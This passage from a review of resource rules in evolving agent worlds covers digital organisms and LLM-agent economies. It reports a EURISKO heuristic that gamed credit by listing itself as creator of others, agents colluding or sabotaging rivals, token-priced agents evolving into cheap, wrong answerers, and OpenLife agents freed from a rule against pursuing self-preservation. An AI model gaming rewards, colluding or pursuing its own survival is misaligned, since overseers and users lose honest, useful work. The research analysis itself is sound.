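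The rate at which resources flow in also matters. Chow, Wilke and colleagues, in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), supplied nine separate resources to a fixed population of 3,000 organisms and varied the inflow over six orders of magnitude. When resources were very scarce, performing new functions used more compute than it gained, and the organisms lived on their basic allowance. At intermediate levels, several species coexisted, up to a maximum of six. At the highest level, the resources were effectively unlimited again, and the species that copied itself fastest took over.

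The diversity at intermediate levels is robust. Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, repeated the set-up 100 times and found an average of 3.55 species. In further runs they cut the population at the halfway point, in the harshest case to a single organism, and the final number of species did not differ significantly. The recovered population as a whole used the nine resources in similar proportions, but its species divided them up differently. This difference was about as large as what arises over the same time without a cut.

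Each task needs its own resource if specialists are to coexist. *Ecology, Spatial Structure, and Selection Pressure Induce Strong Signatures in Phylogenetic Structure* (2024) compares a world where four tasks draw on one pool with worlds where every task has its own pool, which gives specialists the potential to coexist. With one pool, a crowded task depletes the resource for all the others, so switching to a neglected task brings no special benefit. An experimenter who wants several kinds of LLM agent to survive could give translation and mathematics, for example, separate compute budgets.

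### Tokens and model size in the Energy Society

Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charge LLM agents for both the tokens they generate and the size of the model that generates them. A model call costs

C = 0.015 × T × S^0.5

units of energy, where T is the number of tokens, including those used for reasoning, and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. For 5,000 tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model pays 0.015 × 5,000 × 2 = 150 units, while a 9-billion-parameter model pays 225. A correct answer to an easy job earns 200. The small model therefore makes a profit of 50 units, and the large one loses 25 even when its answer is right.

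Hansen and colleagues ran five agents in this world for 30 rounds, using five random seeds for each experiment. Three agents used models with 4 billion parameters, one used a model with 8 billion, and one used a model with 9 billion. Each round offered 12 multiple-choice questions as jobs, worth 200, 500 or 800 units depending on difficulty, and agents that solved the same question split the reward. Before acting, each agent recommended an action to every agent and then chose its own, and all of this used tokens. An agent shut down when its energy reached zero, and only a donation could revive it.

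Agents were prompted to maximise their own energy in one condition and the group's total energy in the other. The table gives averages over the five seeds. Efficiency is the energy an agent gained from jobs per unit it used, so an agent with an efficiency below 1 was running down its reserves.

| Model | Rounds active, own-energy goal | Efficiency, own-energy goal | Rounds active, group goal | Efficiency, group goal |
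|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0.36 |

When agents pursued their own energy, the small models survived every run and the large ones shut down in every run. The largest model, with 9 billion parameters, was charged 1.5 times as much energy per token as the small ones, but this explains only part of the gap, because it also used more than twice as many tokens. It spent 451 units per round on about 10,000 tokens, while the small models spent between 104 and 140 units on roughly 3,500 to 4,700 tokens.

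Hansen and colleagues then removed the size penalty by setting the exponent to 0. No agent shut down under either goal, and all of them gained more energy than they used. But the change also reduced the energy deducted per token for every agent, even the smallest models, whose rate fell from 0.03 to 0.015 units. With the own-energy goal, the two large models had efficiencies of 1.74 and 1.51. If every agent had used 0.03 units per token and behaved the same way, those figures would have halved to about 0.87 and 0.76, and the large models would still have lost energy. So the lower rate partly explains the high survival in this run. The run does support the finding that the large models were less efficient, but there were only two of them, so the cause could be those particular models rather than their size.

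The small models survived better than Hansen and colleagues expected. Under the own-energy goal, all of them still survived all 30 rounds with half as many jobs. Agents also spent less energy choosing a job, perhaps because a shorter list took less thought.

Donations depended on the goal in the prompt. Agents told to maximise their own energy never donated in the main experiment. Under the group goal, the Gemma agent used 29 percent of its actions to donate, and the two large models received almost all the donations, about six each per run. This kept the large models active for longer, but two of the small ones shut down in some runs. Donating was also a poor way to raise the group's total energy, because a donation only moves energy and the revived agents earned less than half a unit for each unit they spent. When Hansen and colleagues removed the size penalty, no agent needed reviving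 and none donated, so the agents had donated to revive others and not to even out energy.

Agents rarely harmed each other openly. In a further experiment, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for one job. Only the 8-billion-parameter model did this, four times across all the runs, and only when agents pursued their own energy. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, and an agent's survival depended on its own energy, so harming a rival gained it little. The result might differ if reproduction depended on each agent's share of the total. However, agents pursuing their own energy more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would have split the reward among their rivals.

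Agents in the Energy Society do not reproduce, so the experiment tests how a resource rule affects survival but does not test evolution. The donations reflect a goal given in the prompt rather than an inherited behaviour. It would become an evolutionary experiment if a program replaced each agent that shuts down with a mutated copy of a survivor. If the copies kept their parent's model, the 4-billion-parameter models would probably soon make up the whole population.

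### Living on a budget in the open world

In the Energy Society, the experimenters set both the price of tokens and the pay for jobs. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) instead made earnings depend on the real economy. The researchers gave six LLM agents long-term memory, internet access and the means to make and receive payments, and observed them for about twelve weeks. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and running out counted as death.

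The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, but none earned enough to keep going, so Masumori and colleagues paid an allowance of 15 dollars a day from 9 May 2026. No agent earned income on its own until mid-June, when a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of one agent's essays. Masumori and colleagues blame the low earnings on both the agents' limited ability to direct their own work and an internet built for human users, with phone checks and sign-up barriers.

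At first, most of the first agent's daily budget went to waking it up, only for it to go back to sleep. A timer woke it every five minutes, and each wake-up cost a few cents. At 3 cents each, the 288 wake-ups in a day would cost $8.64. The researchers later lengthened the interval. If agents had been able to reproduce, one that slept longer could have gained an advantage without being better at earning money.

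OpenLife is an observational study, and its agents had no offspring. Once the allowance began, their survival no longer depended on what they earned. Masumori and colleagues also removed a default instruction against pursuing self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life. Self-initiated activity then rose steeply, but other parts of the system were changing too, so they could not isolate the effect of the new wording. The study shows most clearly how hard it can be to make survival depend on earnings. If agents can't earn their upkeep, the experimenter must either let them all die or subsidise them, and a subsidy that keeps every agent alive removes selection.

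### What a price on compute favours

When tokens have a price, more deliberation helps an agent only if it raises expected income by more than it costs. For example, if 5,000 extra tokens raised the chance of solving a hard job from 40 to 60 percent, expected income at the Energy Society's prices would rise by 160 units. A 4-billion-parameter model would pay 150 units for the tokens and gain 10, while a 9-billion-parameter model would pay 225 and lose 65. On an easy job, the same improvement would add only 40 units, so neither model should use the extra tokens. If agents could reproduce, selection would shorten their reasoning until the last tokens raised expected income by just enough to cover their cost. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens in their market, accuracy collapsed.

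The exponent on model size plays the same role for LLM agents as the slicer power does in Tierra. If an agent's income per token grows with model size S as S^b, and the compute it is charged per token grows as S^a, its income per unit of compute charged varies as S^(b−a), so larger models win only if b exceeds a. Hansen and colleagues set a to 0.5. This undercharges large models, because the arithmetic a standard model does for each token grows roughly in proportion to its size, which would make a equal to 1. Their large models still lost because they earned about as much per round as the small ones while using far more tokens. Large models could win on jobs that small models can't solve at all. If all agents share one model and inherit only a prompt, model size can't evolve, but selection can still act on how many tokens they use.

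Making tokens use up an agent's resources also discourages agents from talking to each other. Hansen and colleagues ran their world without the stage where agents exchange recommendations. With the own-energy goal, four of the five agents became more efficient, and the 9-billion-parameter model stayed active for 15.6 rounds instead of 5.2. But the number of times agents chose the same job rose from 12.8 to 21.0 per run, partly because more agents were still active, and the share of hard jobs they attempted fell from 38 to 20 percent.

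An agent uses energy to write a recommendation, but every active agent can read it. An agent whose prompt made it write very short recommendations would save energy and still benefit from the other agents' recommendations. If energy determined reproduction, such prompts could spread even in a world where discussion helped the group enough to justify the energy it used.

An experimenter who doesn't want to select for brevity can give each agent a free allowance of tokens per job and deduct only the excess from its balance, or give larger rewards for work that needs long reasoning. Avida's organisms evolved longer genomes even though every instruction took processor time to run. This happened because their allowance of processor time grew with genome length, and difficult computations earned them many times more processor time than the extra code used.

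## Using currency as the resource

Money in a simulated world is an entry in a ledger, and the designer writes all of its rules. Food has to grow somewhere before an agent can eat it, and a real machine can run only so many processor steps per second. Money has no such limits. The designer chooses which events create it, which events destroy it, and whether one agent can take it from another. If payments between agents neither create nor destroy money, then over any period

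change in the agents' total money = money entering − money leaving

Agents as a group can then grow richer only through activities that bring in money from outside, so the choice of which activities earn that money strongly influences what evolves.

### Theft, trade and credit from nothing

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) looked for rules under which a population of programs would evolve to solve problems for people. They compared biological ecosystems with markets and with EURISKO, an AI program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb.

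In an ecosystem, one animal can take another's energy by force. Animals can transfer energy or waste it but can't create it, so the prey loses more than the predator gains. Over generations, predators evolve better teeth and prey evolve better armour, but neither produces food. Plants waste energy in a similar way. Trees grow tall trunks to reach the light before their neighbours, although moss or grass could catch the same light.

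In the idealised market that Miller and Drexler describe, agents can't take what others own, so they have to offer the owner something it would rather have. Software can prevent theft completely by giving programs no access to each other's balances, while human societies mostly have to catch thieves afterwards. Miller and Drexler expect agents in such a market to evolve to be "productive and wary", meaning that they make things others will pay for and check what they buy.

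Suppose an agent can spend 2 coins to seize 10 from a neighbour, or spend 2 coins making something that the neighbour will buy for 6. Theft gains it 8 coins and trade gains it 4, so selection favours theft, even though each theft leaves the two agents with 2 fewer coins in total. If the ledger blocks transfers made without the owner's consent, an attempted theft loses the agent 2 coins, so selection favours trade.

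The wider claim that predation dominates nature while trade dominates markets rests on less rigorous evidence. For example, Miller and Drexler point out that ecology textbooks chart who eats whom, while economics textbooks chart who trades with whom. They call many of their points hypotheses and recommend testing them by running such systems.

Even when theft is banned, an agent that gives its goods away steadily loses resources compared with one that doesn't, as Miller and Drexler note. Property rights therefore favour cooperation that benefits both sides, but they don't protect help that uses up the giver's resources and brings no return. A ledger that prevents theft also rules out one selfish strategy before the run begins, which matters if the experiment is meant to test whether selfish agents win.

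If agents can create their own credit, they can gain resources without doing useful work. This happened in EURISKO, which evolved heuristics, or rules of thumb, for subjects such as war games and chip design. Each heuristic had an "interestingness" rating that determined how much processing it received, and some heuristics rated and rewrote others. During one run, a heuristic that did no useful work reached the maximum rating by listing itself as a creator of every highly rated heuristic. Lenat limited the problem by tuning the heuristics by hand and moving some to a protected level that evolution couldn't change.

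Miller and Drexler argue that this repair gives up much of the system's ability to adapt, and that a ban on rating oneself would fail because two heuristics could rate each other. They suggest a currency that only an outside funder can put into the system. Two heuristics that keep paying each other 10 coins never increase their combined balance, and they eventually go bankrupt because both must also pay for processing. A group of any size can survive only if someone outside it pays for what it does, so nobody has to detect the collusion.

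Conservation and property rights leave other problems unsolved. Miller and Drexler list fraud, monopoly, booms and slumps, and public goods, which benefit agents whether or not they have paid. A ledger can block an unauthorised transfer without any information about what is being bought, but blocking fraud would require checking what the seller promised and whether the buyer received it.

### The Hayek machine

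Researchers had already tried to make programs learn by paying one another. In John Holland's classifier systems, from the 1980s, simple rules bid for the chance to act, and the winners paid the rules that had acted just before them. Holland called this a bucket brigade because payment passes back along the line of rules. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* that money could arise from nothing in Holland's scheme. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber added conservation of credit, and Eric Baum then added strict property rights. Baum called the result Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

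Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested their system mainly on a puzzle with coloured blocks. One stack of n blocks serves as a pattern. A matching set of blocks is jumbled across three other stacks, and the system must rebuild the pattern on one of them by moving one block at a time. It receives a reward of n only if it completes the pattern and declares that it has finished. A 100-block problem can take many hundreds of moves, so the difficulty is working out which early moves deserved credit.

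Each agent is a short program with a balance, which Baum and Durdanovic call its wealth. The agents compete in a series of auctions for control of the whole puzzle. In each auction, every agent tries out its program on the current position and assigns a value to the position it would reach. Its bid is that value or its entire balance, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid to the winner of the previous auction and makes its moves. It then collects any reward and the next winner's bid.

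Suppose three agents, acting in turn, solve a ten-block problem with winning bids of 2, 5 and 9. The first pays 2 and receives 5, a gain of 3. The second pays 5 and receives 9, a gain of 4. The third pays 9 and collects the reward of 10, a gain of 1. The first two profit although the reward comes only at the end. Together they gain 8, the reward minus the 2 units that the first agent paid out of the system. An agent that won an auction with a bid of 6 and then scattered the blocks, so that the next agent bid only 3, would lose 3 units.

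When an agent's wealth exceeds ten times the initial endowment, it creates a mutated copy of itself and supplies the child's endowment. Baum and Durdanovic set the endowment to the largest possible reward, so in a run with problems of up to 200 blocks, a child received 200 units and a parent needed more than 2,000. The child then pays its parent one tenth of its profits plus a small constant sum, although any share from zero to a quarter worked about equally well. If an agent's wealth falls below its initial endowment, the program removes it and returns what is left to its parent.

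This is an absolute rule, and the population size varies. But a child is more like an investment than a purchase, because the parent risks only what the child loses and continues to profit if the child does well. Each agent also pays a tax of one millionth of a unit for every instruction it runs, so a million instructions use up the reward for a one-block problem.

At the start no agent has any money, so the endowment is zero and a hand-written agent named Seed produces random programs until one earns a reward. From then on, agents can reproduce only if they have earned enough.

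Baum and Durdanovic first gave the agents a built-in function that counts the blocks already correct. Within a few hundred thousand practice problems, Hayek solved nearly all 100-block problems, and the best run solved almost 90 percent of 200-block problems. The population had at least 1,000 agents, of three kinds. A few cleared wrong blocks off the target stack, most of the others added correct ones, and some declared the puzzle finished. Hundreds of agents acted in sequence on a single large problem.

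Without the counting function, Hayek evolved an approximation of it and solved problems of about 50 blocks. Baum and Durdanovic also tried genetic programming, which evolves whole programs by copying those with the best task scores. Its best result was 80 percent of four-block problems and 30 percent of five-block ones, even when a separate program signaled the finish for it. In Hayek's market, each small program had its own profit and loss, so evolution could improve them one at a time. On a scrambled Rubik's cube, Hayek got about halfway and then stalled because the next useful sequence of moves was too long for mutation to find.

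### When money leaks or appears from nowhere

Baum and Durdanovic also ran the system with its rules broken, sometimes because of bugs in their code. Whenever agents could get money without solving problems, for example because new agents arrived with money from outside, the agents evolved to exploit this and stopped cooperating on the puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic do not trace how this happened, but a newcomer that overbids pays its starting money to the previous winner, so agents can earn money from newcomers whether or not any agent finishes the puzzle.

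When money left too quickly, the economy collapsed, leaving essentially random agents. The tax on computation had to stay below a hundred-thousandth of a unit per instruction. With a higher tax, even agents that made useful moves could not stay solvent, so their children never had a chance to improve on them.

In a third test, the program drew the winner of each auction at random, with chances proportional to the bids, as some designers of classifier systems had recommended. Everything else stayed the same. These runs never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. Baum and Durdanovic attribute the failure to the loss of property rights. Normally, the agent that controls the puzzle can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. Under the random draw, it can lose control to a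 lower bidder.

The experiment can't rule out a simpler explanation, which is that choosing winners at random adds too much noise. If 1,000 agents bid 10 and one bids 11, a random draw weighted by bid would pick the highest bidder in only about one auction in 910. Large problems need long chains of good moves, and a random draw often picks a worse agent regardless of property rights. The test shows that this system needs the highest bidder to win, but it doesn't separate the effect of property rights from the effect of noise. Baum and Durdanovic describe what happened in the runs with leaking or newly created money but give no success rates.

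Hayek was also hard to reproduce. Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a later version with a different programming language for its agents and found that "making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art". When they supplied five rules known to solve the puzzle, their system reached stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 problems. When it had to evolve its own rules, it typically stopped at stacks of five blocks. These results cast doubt on Baum and Durdanovic's statement that the system tolerated most changes to its settings, but they do not refute the original result, because Kwee and colleagues had changed several details, including the reward.

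Hayek enforces ownership by selling the entire puzzle to one agent at a time. This won't work in a world where twenty agents act at once. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose dividing the world into separate goods that agents own and trade. But finding prices at which all the trades match is often computationally intractable, and they assume a method for this rather than provide one. Most designers of agent worlds will have to use simpler protections, such as private balances.

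### Economy of Minds

In 2026 Qi and colleagues rebuilt the Hayek machine with LLM agents and called it Economy of Minds. Every agent uses the same model and has two prompts, one for when it should offer to act and one for what it should do. Most agents can do only part of a task. In the financial tests, for example, each agent could use just one of four research tools.

At each step, the highest bidder among the agents that offer to act wins control and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The last agent to act collects the reward for the result. The first winner's payment and the periodic rent leave the economy. After collecting rent, the program removes bankrupt agents and adds mutated copies of rich agents and amended copies of failed ones.

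Bids work differently from those in Hayek. A newcomer bids slightly more than its highest-bidding rival the first time it offers to act, so it always gets at least one trial, and it keeps that bid for life. Suppose acting in some situation is worth 14 units and the current winner bids 10. That agent earns 4 each time, so it grows rich and has mutated children, which enter with slightly higher bids and take over its work. This can continue until bids come close to 14. An agent that bids 15 loses money until it goes bankrupt. The survivors' bids therefore approach the value of acting, although no single agent learns that value. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, but the fixed rule worked best.

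The published algorithm gives each newcomer its starting wealth without deducting it from a parent, so births bring in money from outside. Baum and Durdanovic blamed this practice for ruining cooperation. Another rule probably limits the damage. If any agent goes bankrupt during a task, the program deletes it, restores the other agents' earlier balances and reruns the task, up to a set number of times. An agent can't keep what it took from a newcomer that went bankrupt in that attempt, but it can keep payments from newcomers that stay solvent.

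Qi and colleagues report large gains. On competition mathematics, a population built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B rose from 15.9 percent to a mean of 43.9 percent across runs, and to 57.0 percent in the best run. A single agent without restrictions scored 51.9 percent. The economy compared better on the other tasks. In arranging calculations on a chip to save time and energy, its average score was 39.3, against 43.1 for a single agent using the same model (lower is better). In writing a program to move data cheaply between cloud providers, its average cost over three attempts was 673, while the best of many separate multi-agent attempts without an evolving market cost 999.

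For the financial questions, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the economy one at a time.

| Version | Mean score (%) | Best run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No mutated copies of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No amended copies of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |
| One agent with all the tools | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Removing the auction made the smallest difference, 4.5 points, which is about one question on the 20-question test. Removing the step that amends failed agents' prompts caused the largest loss. In that step, a language model tries to correct what went wrong, which is closer to repair than to natural selection. The rule that rich agents reproduce therefore can't account for all of the improvement, although removing it also lowered the mean by 19 points.

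Qi and colleagues also added an agent with access to all four tools, to see whether it would take over. Its lineage grew briefly after about eleven tasks and then shrank back to one agent, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight. In this market, a prompt suited to a narrow job earned more than a general one.

The paper also considers agents that collude. Payments within a colluding group cancel out, as in Miller and Drexler's argument about heuristics that pay each other, so a group that loses money in its dealings with other agents goes bankrupt. A group that at least breaks even can survive and may become a monopoly.

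### Two markets for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues removed trade in their October 2026 experiment. Twenty agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their prompts, faced the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. The agents didn't know how the market paid, received no feedback, remembered nothing from earlier rounds and could not communicate, so none could plan to exploit the rules.

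Every agent, including each newcomer, started with 1,000 coins and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The token market charged one coin per token and imposed no fines. The accuracy market didn't charge for tokens but fined agents 500 coins for each wrong answer. To replace a bankrupt agent, the program picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round and asked the language model to rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation".

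A third, neutral condition had no money. Each round, the program randomly picked two agents to replace and the parents of their replacements. Prompts still varied and were passed to offspring, but no prompt had an advantage. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times and used the same ten sets of problems in all three.

If p is the chance of a correct answer and t is the number of tokens, an agent's expected income per round is

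accuracy market: 100 − 500 × (1 − p)

token market: 100 − t

An agent breaks even at 80 percent accuracy in the accuracy market and at 100 tokens in the token market. In the first round, agents answered 37 percent of the problems correctly, so the average agent in the accuracy market lost 215 coins. The average loss in the token market was similar, at 209 coins.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round |
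|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market earned 70 coins. The average agent in the token market still lost 60, so an agent that used 160 tokens every round would go bankrupt in its seventeenth round. Evolution in the token market hadn't finished, and 25 rounds may have been too few. Agents also couldn't avoid using some tokens, because they needed them to submit an answer.

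Many agents were therefore living on their endowments. In the token market, answers brought in 2,000 coins a round, and endowments added almost as much, with an average of 1.99 births a round. That much endowment money could have ruined cooperation in the Hayek machine. In the token market, agents couldn't use it to live off newcomers, because they couldn't take coins from each other's balances.

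The evolved prompts are easy to interpret. In the accuracy market, they told agents to work step by step and double-check their calculations. One prompt in the token market began "You are a silent calculator", and others forbade any reasoning or explanation.

Selection also narrowed the population less in the accuracy market. An average of 5.1 founding families survived there, and the largest made up 47 percent of the final population. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. The parent rule may explain part of the difference. In the accuracy market, a new agent that happened to get its first answer right had the same profit per round, 100 coins, as an older agent that had never made a mistake. A single round is a much better measure of a prompt's typical token use than of its accuracy.

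### What the neutral condition adds

Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it suggests that the language model tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which helps with arithmetic. This tendency of copying itself to shift a trait is the second term in the Price equation.

Pilgrim and colleagues test for selection by comparing the final rounds of the accuracy market and the neutral condition. Accuracy was significantly higher in the accuracy market, but token use was not, so they don't attribute the rise in token use to selection. An experimenter who compared only the first and last rounds of the accuracy market would credit selection with the whole 57-point rise in accuracy, even though accuracy also rose 29 points in the neutral condition. Subtracting those 29 points would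 overcorrect, because the neutral runs had about 48 births each and the accuracy-market runs only about 19, so rewriting had more chances to change the neutral prompts.

In the token market, selection seems to have pushed in the opposite direction to the rewriting. Accuracy fell 27 points from the first round and ended 57 points below the neutral condition. Token use also ended far lower, at 160 compared with 383 in the neutral condition.

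### Traits without a price

Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market neither rewarded nor punished it. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between an agent's average token use and its accuracy was 0.82, where 1 means the two rise together perfectly. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, at 0.78, so selection didn't create it. The model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers reliably, so a prompt that suppresses this working makes it less accurate.

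The Price equation shows how a charge on one trait moves another. Suppose an agent's expected number of offspring falls steadily with token use, so that w = c − b × t, where c and b are positive constants. The selection term for accuracy, z, is then

Cov(w, z) = −b × Cov(t, z)

Selection lowers accuracy even though the rule for offspring doesn't include it, because agents that use more tokens are also more accurate, which makes Cov(t, z) positive. If the two traits had been uncorrelated, the same charge would have shortened the answers without making them less accurate.

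Pilgrim and colleagues say that the resulting agents, which are cheap to run and useless to the customer, resemble the selfish AI that Hendrycks describes. The resemblance is limited, because a wrong answer in this market harms the buyer and takes nothing from other agents. The buyer is a program that pays 100 coins for any number it receives. Miller and Drexler expected wary buyers to drive out worthless goods, but this buyer never checks the answers and can't evolve. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that agents with poor answers would probably do worse where customers verify what they buy, but add that in many settings customers can't or don't.

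One remedy is to fine wrong answers and charge for tokens in the same market. An agent like those that evolved in the accuracy market (94 percent accurate, 443 tokens) would then pay 283 coins more for tokens than one like those in the token market (10 percent, 160 tokens), but on average 420 coins less in fines, leaving it 137 coins better off each round. The accurate agent would keep its advantage until the charge reached about 1.5 coins per token. Payment per answer would also have to rise, since at 100 coins both agents would go bankrupt. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market with both charges but did not run one.

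Other limits affect how far the result extends. The researchers used one model and one kind of problem, and they adjusted the rewriting instruction, population size and number of rounds after a pilot. The two markets differ in both the fine and the token charge, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. Agents never trade or set prices, so the experiment can't show whether they would cheat one another.

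Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because it made the link between length and accuracy easy to predict. Other links may be harder to predict. As an example, they cite the finding that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. Before introducing money, an experimenter can look for such links by rewriting a prompt many times without selection, running each version and measuring which behaviours vary together.

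Charging agents per token can confound experiments on cooperation. Suppose prompts that make agents generous also make them write longer messages. The charge would then reduce giving even if the gifts cost the giver nothing, and an experimenter who looked only at balances might conclude that selfish agents won because they kept more for themselves.

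## Using food and territory as the resource

Food and land have locations, unlike coins in a ledger. An agent can eat only what it can reach, so it competes mostly with its neighbours. Most worlds with food and land are grids of square cells, and agents move from one cell to the next.

In many of these worlds, two agents can't stand on the same cell. The designer can make food grow faster, but the number of cells stays the same. If S is the number of cells, F the food that arrives each round and u the upkeep per agent, the world can sustain at most

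K = min(S, F/u)

agents. With 100 cells and an upkeep of 5 units, 300 units of food can feed 60 agents. Doubling the food would feed 120, but only 100 fit. Once the cells run out, every birth needs a death, as in the earlier example of the ten plots. Memory in Tierra was a space of this kind.

### Echo: a child made of gathered letters

John Holland designed an early world in which agents must collect materials to reproduce. *The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) describes a working version. The resources are letters, and each agent's genome is a string of those letters. An agent copies itself once it has stored enough of each letter to spell out its genome, though the paper's experiments required twice that amount. Parent and child then split what remained after the copy.

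This rule has no exceptions, but the letters an agent needs to produce a child depend on its genome. A longer genome needs more letters, and one with many c's needs many c's. Some agents can't pick up every letter from the ground, so they have to get the missing ones through trade or combat.

An agent that trades gives away only letters it doesn't need for its next copy, whereas the winner of a fight takes everything the loser has, including the letters in its genome. Suppose every genome has 10 letters, so a child requires a store of 20. Killing an agent with an empty store still gives the winner 10 letters, which is half of what a child requires if they are all letters the winner needs.

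The chance to flee limits this reward. If the attacker would win a fight with probability p, its target escapes with the same probability. The attacker therefore kills with probability p(1 − p) and dies with probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.5, both probabilities are 25 percent. At p = 0.8, the attacker kills in 16 percent of attacks and dies in 4 percent. At p = 1, it never kills because the target always escapes.

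Each site in Echo can hold any number of agents, so agents don't compete for space. Sites add new letters every cycle and sometimes take letters from their agents as a tax. An agent with too few letters to cover the tax dies, and its letters return to the site, where other agents can collect them.

### Renewable energy and fixed biomass

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a much larger world of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells, with more than 60,000 agents. Each agent has its own small neural network, receives no rewards and learns nothing during its life, so behaviour changes only through mutation when a parent copies its network to a child.

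Agents need water, energy and biomass. Each action uses some water, which returns to the landscape and flows downhill, and some energy, which disappears. New energy grows slowly on loose biomass on the ground. The total amount of biomass never changes. Every agent's body contains a fixed amount of biomass, and a parent must gather the same amount again for its child.

The world therefore combines a renewable resource with a fixed one, and a simple balance shows how they interact. Let B be the total biomass, m the biomass in one agent, g the energy that grows on each free unit of biomass per step, and e the energy an agent uses per step. With N agents alive, B − mN units of biomass are free. Energy supply matches use when g(B − mN) = eN, which gives

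N = gB / (e + gm)

If B is 1,000, m is 10 and e is 1, a growth rate of 0.01 supports about 9 agents, a rate of 0.1 supports 50, and a rate of 1 supports 91. No growth rate can support more than 100, because 100 bodies would contain all the biomass. This calculation leaves out water and assumes agents can reach all the energy.

Bejjani and colleagues varied the initial biomass in a 256 by 256 cell world with a beach and water covering part of the map. They ran four random seeds per setting and excluded runs that went extinct from the average maximum population.

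| Share of cells with biomass at the start | Average maximum population |
|---|---|
| 1/16 | 1,608 |
| 1/8 | 2,466 |
| 1/4 | 3,786 |
| 1/2 | 5,353 |

The population grew 3.3-fold when the density increased eightfold. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the 2,048 founders, whose bodies added the same amount of biomass at every density. Leaving out extinct runs may also inflate the population figures for the poorest worlds, where extinction was more common.

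The number of founders mattered much less. After the start, the population reached an average maximum of 3,178 in runs that began with 128 agents and 4,026 in runs that began with 8,192. Increasing the number of founders 64-fold thus raised the maximum by only 27 percent, and Bejjani and colleagues attribute some of that increase to the biomass the extra founders carried. Adding resources is therefore a better way to get a larger population than adding founders.

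### How a population lost its biomass

A fixed total doesn't protect a population if the resource ends up out of reach. On the beach, agents without a sense of direction wandered out of the water, failed to find their way back and died of thirst, leaving their biomass where they died. In one run, nearly all the biomass was on dry land after 125,000 steps, and the last agent died at about step 185,000.

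Agents with a built-in compass often evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water, which brought the stranded biomass back into use. The table shows how many runs out of four went extinct within two million steps.

| Cells per side | Extinct with a compass | Extinct without a compass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 0 | 4 |
| 256 | 0 | 4 |
| 128 | 1 | 4 |
| 64 | 3 | 4 |

The size of each world mattered even when the total area was the same. Bejjani and colleagues compared four worlds of 512 by 512 cells with 64 worlds of 128 by 128, using the same total number of founders. Agents with a compass evolved the inland trips in all four large worlds, but many of the small populations died out. A small population is more likely to die out before a useful mutation appears.

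### What predation paid

In a separate set of worlds covered by ocean, agents could attack. One attack killed every agent in a three-by-three block of cells in front of the attacker. The victims' resources dropped onto the cells where they stood, so the killer had to walk there and eat them over several turns. John (2026) writes in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an article from the institute behind the study, that the winner gets all the contested resources. The rules don't guarantee this, because another agent may reach the resources first.

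Agents that could see nearby cells attacked less often than blind ones but killed more agents per attack. In worlds of 512 by 512 cells, sighted agents used about 1.5 percent of their actions to attack and killed 0.75 agents per attack, compared with 4.5 percent and 0.38 for blind agents. Multiplying these averages suggests that attacks killed roughly one in 90 sighted agents per step and one in 60 blind agents.

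The sighted populations were also more than twice as large on the same amount of biomass, averaging 16,345 agents against 7,323. They moved less, ate more and held 37 percent of all biomass in their bodies, compared with 19 percent for blind agents. Better foraging could therefore increase the population even though total biomass was fixed, because so much of it lay unused. Land was also plentiful, since 16,345 agents occupy only about 6 percent of the cells, so the main gain from winning a fight was the victim's biomass.

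Bejjani and colleagues then weakened the attack so that it removed half of an agent's maximum health instead of all of it. Agents attacked much less, each attack killed fewer agents, and populations grew. Halving the damage again made little difference. A designer can therefore make violence rarer by reducing attack damage, without changing the food supply.

### Living on food that spreads

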